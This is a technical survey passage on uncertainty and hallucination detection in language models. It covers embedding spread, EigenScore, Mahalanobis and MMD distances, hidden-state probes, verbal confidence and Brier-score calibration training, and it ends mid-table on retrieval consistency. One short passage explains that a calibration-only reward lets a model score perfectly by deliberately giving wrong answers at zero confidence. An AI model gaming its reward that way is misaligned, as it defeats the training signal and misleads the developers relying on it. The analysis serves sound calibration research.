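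Default settings also differ between models. *Generating with Confidence* used each model's defaults, which were a temperature of 1 for most models but 0.6 for Llama 2. Llama 2 also had a top-p of 0.9, which restricts sampling to the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. On the bridge question at T = 1, that would exclude 1928 and reduce the entropy from 0.90 to 0.64. A developer who compares signals between models should therefore record both temperature and top-p.

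An API could also accept a temperature setting without applying it. To check, a developer can choose a question the model is uncertain about and send it ten times at a temperature of 0.1 and ten times at 1. For the bridge question, all ten answers should agree 99% of the time at 0.1 and less than 1% of the time at 1.

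## Measuring distance in latent space and training classifiers on hidden states

A system that samples several answers must then compare them. An entailment model can do this pair by pair, but it takes less compute to map each answer to a point in latent space and measure the distances between the points. Researchers use distances in latent space for three purposes, which need different data and detect different problems.

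| Distance measured | Example | What it needs | Score is high when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between sampled answers | Semantic embedding uncertainty, EigenScore | Several answers to the question | The answers are spread out |
| From a hidden state to a reference set | Mahalanobis distance | Hidden states of earlier answers | The answer is unusual |
| Between the prompt and the response | Maximum mean discrepancy | Hidden states of both texts | The response departs from the prompt |

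A probe works differently. It is a small classifier that learns from labelled answers which direction in the space goes with errors.

### The spread of sampled answers

Semantic embedding uncertainty, a black-box signal, is the simplest measure of spread. A separate model embeds each sampled answer, and the score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs.

Embedding distance is poor at separating sentences that differ only in a date. An embedding summarizes a whole text, and developers train embedding models to place texts on the same subject near each other. Suppose, for simplicity, that an embedding is the sum of one vector per token. Each vector has length 1 and is at right angles to the others, except that the vectors for 1931 and 1913 have a cosine similarity of 0.8 because years occur in similar contexts. "It opened in 1931." and "It opened in 1913." share four of their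 five tokens, counting the period, so their similarity is (4 + 0.8) / 5 = 0.96.

Among the ten answers about the bridge, 18 of the 45 pairs agree on the year and 27 do not. If the pairs that agree have a similarity of 1, the score is 27 × 0.04 / 45 = 0.024. Ten answers that all give 1931 in different words, with an average similarity of 0.9, would score 0.10 and appear about four times as uncertain. An accurate entailment model would separate answers that give different years and group those that differ only in wording.

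Embeddings work better than this example suggests. In Wang and Zhang's comparison of sampling methods, embedding methods ranked slightly below every entailment method except semantic entropy, which they beat. The gap depended on the model. For the small Qwen3-4B, average embedding similarity had an AUROC of 0.770 and SelfCheckGPT 0.801, but for GPT-5-mini the two were almost equal. But the embedding methods had the worst calibration errors of the 11 methods tested, at about 0.2, probably because nearly all answers to the same question have similar embeddings, so the scores cluster at the confident end.

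Developers may still prefer embeddings for their speed. *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)* (2026) replaces the entailment model in kernel language entropy with embeddings, so ten answers require ten embeddings instead of 90 entailment runs. Its function for converting distances to similarities can magnify small differences, but it magnifies differences in wording along with differences in dates.

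EigenScore, which Chao Chen and colleagues published in 2024, uses the language model's own hidden states. It takes one hidden state from a middle layer for each of K sampled answers and computes their covariance matrix, which records how the states vary together. The eigenvalues λ of this matrix measure the spread along its main directions:

EigenScore = (1/K) × Σ ln λᵢ

A small constant added to each eigenvalue keeps the logarithm defined when the answers don't vary. The score is higher when the answers vary in several independent ways. For example, the logarithms of 4 and 4 add up to 2.77, while those of 7.9 and 0.1 add up to −0.24, even though both pairs of eigenvalues have the same total spread.

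Measuring the spread of sampled answers in hidden states has not proved clearly better than measuring it from their text. *Probabilistic Distances-Based Hallucination Detection in LLMs with RAG* (Oblovatny, Kuleshova et al., 2025) compared EigenScore with semantic entropy on three older open models. On CoQA, which has conversational questions about passages, EigenScore had AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.74 and semantic entropy had 0.76 to 0.83. On questions about web passages, both were close to chance. Like other measures of agreement, EigenScore misses errors that the model repeats in every sample.

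### Distance from typical answers

A system can avoid sampling by asking how unusual a single answer's hidden state is. The Mahalanobis distance measures this relative to a reference set, such as the hidden states of 1,000 earlier answers:

D(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Here h is the new hidden state, μ is the mean of the reference set and Σ is its covariance matrix. Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers, with means of 0, variances of 4 and 0.25, and no correlation. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 units from the mean in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are √(4/4) = 1 and √(4/0.25) = 4, because a value of 2 is common for the first number and very rare for the second.

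Mahalanobis distance has two well-known variants. Relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the answer's distance to a background set of general text, so an answer scores high only if it is unusual for the task in particular. Robust density estimation first reduces the number of dimensions and limits the influence of outliers.

All three did badly in the tests by Agnimo and colleagues. Mahalanobis distance and its relative version each ranked among the worst five of 46 signals in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model, and robust density estimation did so in 7. A signal ranked at random would be among the worst five in about one of the 12. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that false answers need not look unusual, because they come from the same model as the right ones. For example, "It opened in 1913" is just as typical an answer to a question about a bridge as "It opened in 1931".

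Poor estimates of the covariance matrix may also have contributed. A hidden state in the 7-billion-parameter models has 4,096 numbers, so the matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, but the study had only 1,000 training examples per task. More data would improve the estimate but would not make a typical false answer look unusual. The distance may be more useful for recognizing questions unlike those the developer used to test the system.

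Another approach compares an answer's distance from two reference sets, one of true answers and one of false ones. Ricco, Cima and Di Pietro (2025), in *Hallucination Detection*, classified answers this way with 66% accuracy in their best configuration. However, all their false answers came from Llama 2 and all their true ones from Llama 3. They asked both models 64 questions about events after Llama 2's training data ended, and assumed that Llama 3 answered correctly. The distances may therefore reflect differences between the two models' writing styles rather than between true and false answers.

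### Distance between a prompt and its response

When a user supplies a document, an unsupported answer might have hidden states that differ from those of the prompt. Oblovatny and colleagues test this idea with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two clouds of points, one for the prompt's tokens and one for the response's:

MMD² = (average similarity within the prompt) + (average similarity within the response) − 2 × (average similarity between them)

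The similarity of two tokens is 1 if their hidden states are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. To compare two texts, the method adds the average similarity within each text and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. If the averages within the texts are 0.5 and 0.6 and the average between them is 0.5, the result is 0.1. If the average between them falls to 0.4, the result rises to 0.3. To make short and long texts comparable, the method recalculates the result 2,048 times with random weights and checks how often the new result is at least as large as the original. It does this for up to six attention heads, the parts of a layer that each compute their own attention weights, and averages the scores. It selects the heads using labelled examples.

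The table gives the range of AUROCs for the three models, with the highest token entropy in the response as a comparison.

| Task | Labels from | MMD | Highest token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about web passages | People | 0.64–0.69 | 0.62–0.68 |
| News summaries | People | 0.53–0.60 | 0.53–0.60 |
| CoQA | GPT-4o | 0.68–0.84 | 0.65–0.73 |
| SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages) | GPT-4o | 0.78–0.94 | 0.73–0.78 |

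On the longer texts that people labelled, MMD barely improved on a signal that needs only token probabilities. It did much better on SQuAD. In the paper's main table, the scores for XSum, a set of news summaries, are copies of the SQuAD column. Later tables give 0.55 to 0.60 for XSum.

Oblovatny and colleagues also chose the attention heads using examples of entailment and contradiction, which removes the need for labelled hallucinations, but the results depended on the entailment dataset. With heads chosen on one dataset, the AUROCs on SQuAD were 0.86, 0.54 and 0.94 for the three models. With another, they were 0.41, 0.40 and 0.43, which is worse than guessing. A developer without labelled answers could not tell which result to expect. A more basic problem is that a wrong answer can stay close to the document, as it would if it copied a sentence from a local history but swapped two digits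 of the year.

### Learning a direction with a probe

Distance from a centre ignores which side of it a point is on. In the two-number example, (0, 2) and (0, −2) both have a Mahalanobis distance of 4. If wrong answers mostly lie above the centre and right ones below it, distance cannot separate them, but a linear probe can. It calculates the probability of an error as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

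where the weights w give the direction and b shifts the threshold. With w = (0, 1) and b = 0, the point (0, 2) gets a probability of 0.88 and (0, −2) gets 0.12. To train the probe, a developer labels a set of the model's answers as right or wrong, saves a hidden state for each, and adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible.

*From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 kinds of input for probes on five open models and seven datasets. Elaborate inputs, including distances from a reference set, rarely beat plain hidden states or attention weights when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. Most of the benefit of training data came from the first 128 to 256 labelled answers. Probes trained on labels from a language model did better than those trained on ROUGE labels. Asking a model for a one-sentence explanation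 generally made its errors harder to detect, so the researchers recommend having it answer directly.

A probe can use attention weights as a more compact input than hidden states. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (Van Dijk, 2026) measures how far each attention head's weights are from an even spread over the preceding tokens, which gives one number per head. For Llama 3.2 3B on trivia questions, a probe trained on these numbers had an AUROC of 0.835, compared with 0.850 for a hidden-state probe in an earlier study. Removing the 50 most heavily weighted heads did not lower the score, so the information is not confined to a few heads.

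### Choosing the layer and the token

A probe normally uses hidden states from only a few layers and tokens. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports that the best layers were 13 to 18 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B, but 19 to 25 of 28 in a Qwen model. No fixed position works for every model, so developers choose the layer using validation data.

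That data should include more than one kind of statement. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements separated true from false almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, the same probes had an AUROC of about 0 on negated versions of the statements, so they classified true ones as false and false ones as true. Probes at middle layers worked on both versions. A developer who tested only affirmative statements would have missed the problem with the early layers.

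According to research by Hadas Orgad and colleagues, described in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), the hidden states at the tokens that state the fact contain the most information about whether an answer is correct. In the bridge answer, that token is "1931". Using the last token or the average over the answer is simpler, because the system doesn't have to locate the fact. In a long answer, however, an average would dilute the effect of one wrong date, as an average token probability does.

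### Predicting semantic entropy from one answer

In 2024, Kossen and colleagues introduced semantic entropy probes, which avoid the work of labelling answers as right or wrong. The developer samples several answers to each training question, computes their semantic entropy, and trains the probe to predict that value from a hidden state. Once trained, the probe needs only one pass through the model and no sampling. Its errors add to those of semantic entropy, and it detects wrong answers somewhat less well than sampling does.

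Such a probe learns to predict disagreement rather than error, so it also learns to treat questions as safe when the model repeats the same wrong answer. A probe trained on correctness labels could in principle do better. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model's sampled answers to a mathematics question agree on a wrong result, but its hidden state lies near a direction associated with uncertainty. Answer agreement and the hidden state can therefore give different signals, but this is a single example from a model with only half a billion parameters.

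### Detecting invented names and dates during generation

A probe can also check each token as the model writes it. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, did this for names, dates, citations and other entities, which are easier to mark than whole claims. They asked models for long, detailed answers on subjects such as biology, famous people and court cases. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web for each entity and labelled it as supported, unsupported or unverifiable. The researchers counted unsupported and unverifiable entities as hallucinations.

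The labels contain a fair number of errors. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with 84% of the labels. When the researchers inserted 904 errors into Wikipedia passages, the labelling system found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

Often only one token in a marked entity is wrong, such as the final "02" in "born in 2002". Training therefore starts with every token and gradually shifts to the highest-scoring token in each entity. This trains the probe to give at least one token in an invented entity a high score and every token in a real entity a low score. The probe uses the hidden state about 95% of the way through the model's layers and adds almost no computation.

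For long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long texts. Training small additional weights inside the language model along with the probe raised the probe's AUROC to 0.90. Those weights can change what the model writes, so the training included a penalty to limit the change. Because the probe works during generation, a system can stop an answer before it presents an invented court case to the user.

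### Transfer to new topics and tasks

High scores on one dataset are weak evidence that a probe will work elsewhere. Aiersilan reports AUROCs of 0.904 to 1.000 on held-out parts of the same benchmarks used for training, while methods based on sampling reached at most 0.541. Two of the four benchmarks, HaluEval and FEVER, supply the false statements themselves. A classifier can do well on these by learning how their writers word falsehoods. Methods based on sampling are at a disadvantage when the model being tested did not write the text.

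Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to remove such shortcuts. They added the word "True" or "False" after each of the model's own answers and trained the probe to predict whether that word was correct. Right and wrong answers appeared equally often with each word, so the probe could not succeed using only the answer's length or style. They trained these balanced probes and ordinary ones on TriviaQA, then tested them without retraining on two other sets, including PopQA, which covers less famous subjects.

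| Model | Probe | TriviaQA | HaluEval questions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Ordinary | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Balanced | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Ordinary | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Balanced | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Ordinary | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Balanced | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

The balanced probes transferred better in five of six cases. This result supports the idea that ordinary probes learn shortcuts, but the two kinds of probe also used hidden states at different tokens, which could explain some of the gain. On PopQA, the models often asked for clarification instead of answering, and the labelling software counted these replies as wrong. A probe could therefore have scored well partly by recognizing requests for clarification.

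The probes in the table are small neural networks, and on TriviaQA with the balanced labels they beat the best linear probes by 0.05 to 0.10. Aiersilan found that such networks rarely gained more than 0.01, and Srey and colleagues found that they generally transferred worse. The balanced labels may explain the disagreement. With these labels, the right prediction depends on the combination of whether the answer is correct and which word follows it, and a linear probe cannot compute that combination unless the hidden state already contains it. The result is therefore weak evidence that ordinary correctness labels need a more complex probe.

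Probes work more reliably across datasets when they are trained on several of them. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, had average AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.66 on other datasets. Training on three datasets and testing on a fourth raised the average for Qwen2-7B from 0.66 to 0.91, but the gains were much smaller for the GPT-2 models. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), which tested Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on one of five types of factual statement worked on the other four but failed to detect lies told to please the user. Probes trained on all the types of truth and lying together worked well on every type.

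Probes may transfer well to other datasets in one model but not in another. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared each probe's accuracy with that of always guessing the more common label. For a Llama model, the probes beat this baseline by 18.9 percentage points on the dataset they were trained on and by 15.2 points on others. Probes for a Gemma model beat it by more on their own dataset but fell below it on the others.

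Probes are even harder to transfer from short answers to long texts. Srey and colleagues trained probes on seven sets of short questions and applied them to individual claims in long texts about eight kinds of subject, such as films, cities and inventions. For Qwen3-8B, some of the probes were among the best signals. For Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, signals that need no training were often as good or better, and some probes did little better than guessing on particular subjects. The best probes used summaries, such as the variation between hidden states or the probabilities of the top candidate tokens, which contain less detail about the training questions than plain hidden states do. Obeso and colleagues found that transfer works better in the opposite direction, as probes trained on long texts also worked on short questions.

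A developer should therefore treat a ready-made probe as a starting point and collect a few hundred labelled answers from the intended task. The probe's score on its original benchmark is a poor guide to how many errors it will catch on that task.

### Using a probe with other models

A probe's weights work only for the model whose hidden states they were trained on. The 500th number in a Llama hidden state has no particular relation to the 500th number in a Qwen one, so a w trained on one model would point in a meaningless direction in the other. *Grounding Probes* (2026) notes that each of its probes is tied to a single model, layer and numerical precision. Changing models requires running the training texts through the new model and fitting a new probe. Processing the texts takes less than an hour on a data-centre graphics processor.

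A probe can use hidden states from a different model than the one that wrote the answer. For example, an open model can process a commercial system's text and supply the hidden states. *Grounding Probes* does this for answers based on documents, and Obeso and colleagues found that their probes could detect invented entities in other models' writing. Developers can therefore use probes without access to the internal states of the model that writes the answers.

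The method probably works better for answers based on a document than for facts recalled from memory. If the prompt includes a local history that gives a bridge's opening date, a second model can compare the history with the answer. Without the document, the second model may lack the date even if the first model has it. The second model's hidden states would then reflect its own missing knowledge, and the system would flag a correct answer.

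### Truth, familiarity or doubt

Researchers disagree about what a successful probe detects. It might respond to whether a statement is true, to whether the model is familiar with the subject, or to the model's own doubt about its answer. All three usually coincide, because models make most of their errors on obscure subjects about which they are also unsure. They come apart in cases like these:

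| Answer | Flagged by a truth probe | Flagged by a familiarity probe | Flagged by a doubt probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right year for an obscure bridge, which the model learned well | No | Yes | No |
| Wrong year for a famous bridge, repeated from a widely copied web page | Yes | No | No |
| Right year for a famous bridge, chosen from two that seemed equally likely | No | No | Yes |

The best evidence that hidden states carry a truth signal comes from simple statements. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that one direction in a model's hidden states separates true statements from false ones, even on new subjects. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares their results with a classifier that uses only the wording. Both methods were trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller, then tested on Spanish translations. The wording classifier was right 49% of the time,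 while probes on two Llama 2 models were right 97% of the time. The probes probably weren't relying on familiarity, because true and false comparisons contain equally common numbers.

In the same comparison, however, probes trained only on "larger than" statements did poorly on "smaller than" statements. They were right 7% of the time for the 13-billion-parameter model and 55% for the 70-billion-parameter one. The smaller model's probe had evidently learned something close to whether the first number was larger, which makes a "larger than" statement true but a "smaller than" statement false.

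*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) describes earlier research in which probes transferred between similar tasks, such as recalling facts, but not between very different ones. The researchers concluded that models represent several kinds of truthfulness instead of one. The success of joint training doesn't rule this out, since a probe trained on many tasks could combine several narrow signals.

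Obeso and colleagues cite separate evidence that models represent familiarity. Researchers have found directions that indicate whether a model knows an entity, and these directions affect whether it answers or declines. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* measured familiarity and factual reliability separately in a family of Polish models and found that they diverge. Obeso and colleagues' own probe may depend partly on familiarity, because they labelled entities as hallucinated when a web search could not confirm them, which would often include real but obscure people.

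Successful transfer to new datasets can't rule out the third possibility, because doubt could accompany errors on every dataset. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites work by Lu that makes this point using cases where the correct answer conflicts with the model's own judgement. It also cites Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who argue that existing probes are unlikely to measure what a model believes.

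If nothing in a model's training indicated when the bridge opened, its hidden states cannot encode that 1931 is false, and a probe can at most detect that the model lacks the fact. The distinction matters for errors that the model repeats in every sample, because the sampled answers then show no uncertainty. A developer can test whether a probe catches these errors by measuring its AUROC only on questions where all the sampled answers agree. If the AUROC is close to 0.5, the probe saves the computation that sampling requires but doesn't catch the errors that sampling misses.

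## Asking the model how sure it is

A developer who can't read a model's hidden states can still ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. This requires only the model's text output, often just one reply. But the model generates its stated confidence in the same way as its answer, and the confidence can be just as wrong.

### Ways of asking

The simplest request is for a number after the answer. The model might reason about the bridge, answer "1931" and add "Confidence: 90%".

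A developer can also ask for several candidate answers with a probability for each. One version adds the option "None of the above" and requires the probabilities to add up to 1. For the bridge question, the model might give 0.55 to 1931, 0.25 to 1913, 0.05 to 1928 and 0.15 to none of them. This format makes the model compare 1931 with the alternatives and lets it state a probability that every candidate is wrong.

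Hedging words can serve the same purpose if a program converts them into numbers. It might count "I am not very sure" as 0.3, using values that people assigned to each phrase or that were fitted to labelled answers. The conversion is easier when the model must choose from a fixed list of phrases. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) lists ten with their probability ranges, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1).

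Saurav Kadavath and colleagues introduced a different approach in 2022, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. The developer shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and uses the probability of the token "true" as the confidence. *EpiCaR* (2026) uses a version with "yes" and "no":

confidence = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If "yes" has a probability of 0.45 and "no" 0.15, the confidence is 0.75. Unlike the probability of the answer itself, this confidence doesn't fall just because the model could have worded the answer in many ways. Calculating it requires token probabilities. Without them, a developer can have the model choose between "correct", "incorrect" and "not sure", and count these as 1, 0 and 0.5.

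### How well stated confidence detects errors

Wang and Zhang compared the text-only ways of asking on the same four models and three question sets that they used for their sampling methods. They used either one reply per question or five. With five, the system groups the answers by meaning, averages the stated confidence in each group and shows an answer from the group with the highest average.

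| Way of asking | AUROC, one reply | AUROC, five replies | ECE, one reply | ECE, five replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Two candidates with probabilities | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Candidates and "None of the above" | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Hedging words | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Asking the model for alternative answers improves its confidence estimates and takes little extra computation. When "None of the above" was included as an option, a single reply did about as well as semantic entropy computed from five samples, which had an AUROC of 0.76. Hedging words did worst on every measure.

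Part of the gain from five replies comes from agreement between the answers. Suppose three replies give 1931 with confidences of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, and two give 1913. Counting the two other replies as 0 gives 1931 an average of 0.52, far below the confidence stated in any of the three replies that chose it. The stated confidences probably add something to agreement, because SelfCheckGPT, the best of the pure sampling methods, reached only 0.78. The comparison isn't exact, though, since the sampling methods judged a separately generated answer.

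Results also varied widely between models. When models gave one confidence number in one reply, the ECE averaged 0.43 for the small Qwen3-4B but only 0.06 for GPT-5-mini, the most accurate model in the test. GPT-5-mini therefore had little overconfidence to correct. On the CoQA questions about passages, using five replies raised its ECE from 0.01 to 0.11. It answers about 95% of those questions correctly, so a few inconsistent replies are enough to push its confidence below its accuracy.

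Extra replies did not clearly help GPT-5-mini's ranking of answers either. When the prompt listed candidate answers and "None of the above", its AUROC averaged 0.82 with one reply and 0.81 with five, compared with 0.77 for the best sampling method. These figures are rough because the model made few errors on CoQA. Still, they are a reason for a developer using a strong model to test a single well-designed request before paying for repeated sampling.

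### Confidence as a manner of speaking

The position paper *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a language model learns how people express confidence but not how often they are right. Text that says "I'm 90% sure" rarely also says how often the writer's 90% claims turned out to be true, so a model can learn when the phrase sounds natural without learning how accurate such claims should be.

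Many models do seem to state the same few confidence numbers out of habit. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses to each of a large set of mathematics problems from three open models with up to 8 billion parameters. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and the wrong answers clustered at the same few high values as the right ones. Recalibration can't separate right answers from wrong ones when their stated confidence is nearly the same.

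*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) argues that, for the models and task studied, stated confidence works as a yes-or-no check on whether the output looks plausible. If that is right, a model might state low confidence in an opening date of 1731 for a steel railway bridge, but high confidence in both 1931 and 1913. Such a check would catch absurd answers but not plausible errors, which people are also likely to miss.

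### Whether stated confidence matches internal signals

In at least some models, stated confidence is more than a stock phrase. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) found that when Gemma 3 27B answered trivia questions, its hidden state at the line break after the answer contained information about confidence before the model had to state it.

To test whether the model uses this information, they replaced that hidden state with one from another question. When the replacement came from a question on which the model had stated low confidence, the model's stated confidence fell, even though the question and answer in the prompt were unchanged. Replacements from questions with similar confidence had much less effect. Several of the experiments gave similar results on a reasoning model, Magistral Small.

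Kumaran and colleagues also found that six measures of token probability together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the hidden state after the answer explained 38%. They conclude that the model makes a richer assessment of its answer than token probabilities provide. That assessment is different but was not more accurate, as stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

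In smaller models, stated confidence seems to omit much of the model's internal information about likely errors. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes earlier tests in which probes on hidden states had AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was close to chance. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, investigated why in three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state. In Qwen2.5-7B, the two probes' directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04.

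Miao and Ungar conclude that the model represents its accuracy well but doesn't use that information when it states its confidence. The angle alone is weak evidence for this, because almost any two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The earlier comparison of probes with stated confidence is more convincing, since it measures how well each detects errors.

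Whether the model rates its confidence in the same reply as its answer may also matter. When the model rated its confidence without solving the problem, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were weakly aligned, with a similarity of up to 0.26. When it solved the problem and rated itself in the same reply, they pointed in opposing directions, with a similarity as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar therefore keep the two tasks in separate runs. But the models that Wang and Zhang tested reasoned, answered and rated themselves in one reply, and their ratings were still informative.

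In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) identified components of two 3-billion-parameter models that raise the stated confidence in wrong answers. They replaced each wrong answer in the prompt with the right one, changing nothing else, and selected cases where the swap lowered the model's confidence. They then traced which components were responsible. Replacing the outputs of ten components with average values reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of Llama 3.2 3B from 0.57 to 0.02 on questions about less famous subjects.

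The low ECE makes the stronger adjustment look better than it is. A gentler adjustment had a higher ECE, 0.06, but a better Brier score, 0.146 instead of 0.161. The answers were the same in both cases, so the stronger adjustment must have removed some of the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers, which ECE does not measure.

Stated confidence also tends to miss errors that no rewording corrects. Kim and colleagues found that signals from hidden states are more informative about these errors, while verbal signals work best on answers in which the model expresses doubt.

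### Training that rewards calibrated confidence

Developers can train a model to state better numbers. In *reinforcement learning*, the model generates answers and the training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier-score term to the usual reward for a correct answer:

reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q = p, where it equals p − p(1 − p) = p². Suppose 1931 has a 60% chance of being right and 1913 a 30% chance. Answering 1931 with a confidence of 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, while stating 0.95 earns 0.24. Answering 1913 with a confidence of 0.3 earns 0.09. The expected reward is therefore highest when the model gives the most likely answer and states its confidence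 accurately.

Both terms are necessary. With the Brier term alone, a model could get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods that rewarded only calibration carry this risk.

This reward trains a model to admit doubt but not to abstain. If "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer with a confidence of 0, it scores 0, and any guess with an honest confidence scores at least as much. The system therefore still needs a threshold for withholding answers. Training the model itself to abstain would require a reward like the one Kalai and colleagues propose for benchmarks, in which a wrong answer scores less than no answer.

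Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a version of HotpotQA with some of the necessary evidence removed. They then tested it on six other question sets, including trivia, science and mathematics.

| Training | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, HotpotQA | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
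| Reward with the Brier term | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The new reward barely affected accuracy on HotpotQA (62.1%, compared with 63.0% for the ordinary reward). Calibration improved on new tasks too, but the ECE there was still high, at 0.21. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers. For example, it might give 1931 a confidence of 0.7 in one reply and 1913 a confidence of 0.6 in another.

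The improvement in ranking is less clear. On HotpotQA, the average token probability of the answer from the model trained with the ordinary reward had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly above the 0.69 for the new method's stated confidence. On the other datasets, token probability had an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.68 for stated confidence. A developer with access to token probabilities should therefore compare both signals on the intended task.

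Most of the gain in calibration came from the change in reward. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term in its reward had an ECE of 0.09 without the analysis and 0.03 with it, but the analysis more than doubled the length of its replies.

### Reasoning models

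A reasoning model can state its confidence before or after it reasons. *CALIBER* (2026) treats confidence before reasoning as an estimate of whether the model can solve the problem, and confidence after reasoning as an estimate of whether the particular answer is right. A system needs the later estimate to decide whether to display "1931", but it could use the earlier one to decide whether to look for evidence first.

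Longer reasoning doesn't reliably make the confidence a model then states more accurate. Damani and colleagues cite a study by Mei and colleagues in which reasoning models could become more overconfident as they reasoned more deeply. But that study and one by Yoon and colleagues found that slow thinking and introspection can improve calibration.

Training with the Brier term was also less effective on a newer reasoning model. Wang and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems. The ECE fell from 0.34 to 0.14 on mathematics and from 0.47 to 0.31 on general questions, but the trained model still didn't adjust its confidence enough to the difficulty of the task. Its accuracy was 39% lower on one set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, while its average confidence was only 10% lower.

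They trace the problem to the model repeatedly stating the same few high numbers. Reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers the model produces. If it states 0.6 in 1% of its replies, training can rarely reward 0.6, even where it would have scored better than 0.95. Wang and colleagues prove that the strength of the training signal for or against any number is proportional to how often the model states it.

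Their remedy is to fine-tune the model on example answers before reinforcement learning. For each training question, they sample 50 answers and set each answer's target confidence halfway between the share of right answers and that answer's own score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the target is 0.8 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one. They use equal numbers of examples for each target value so that training covers the whole range. The model learns to state its confidence from all the examples but learns reasoning only from the correct ones.

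| Training of Qwen3-8B | ECE, mathematics | ECE, general questions | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Brier-term reward only | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Fine-tuning, then Brier-term reward | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

Fine-tuning alone made the ranking worse on general questions, so the reinforcement learning was necessary too. The extra stage also improved four other methods of rewarding calibrated confidence, but none of the five brought the ECE on general questions below 0.17. These experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and larger models may transfer better. Until someone shows that they do, a developer should recalibrate even a specially trained model's stated confidence on labelled answers from the intended task.

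## Checking the answer against retrieved documents

Documents can add evidence from outside the model, unlike its stated confidence, token probabilities and hidden states. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program called a retriever finds passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. (A fact-checking backend searches for evidence after the model has answered.) A developer can then check whether the passages agree with one another and whether they support the answer.

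### Four measures of retrieval consistency

"Retrieval consistency" can refer to at least four measurements. Suppose the retriever finds three passages about the bridge. A tourist website and a travel blog say it opened in 1913, and a local history says 1931. With all three passages in the prompt, the model answers "It opened in 1913".

| Measure | How to compute it | On the bridge question |
|---|---|---|
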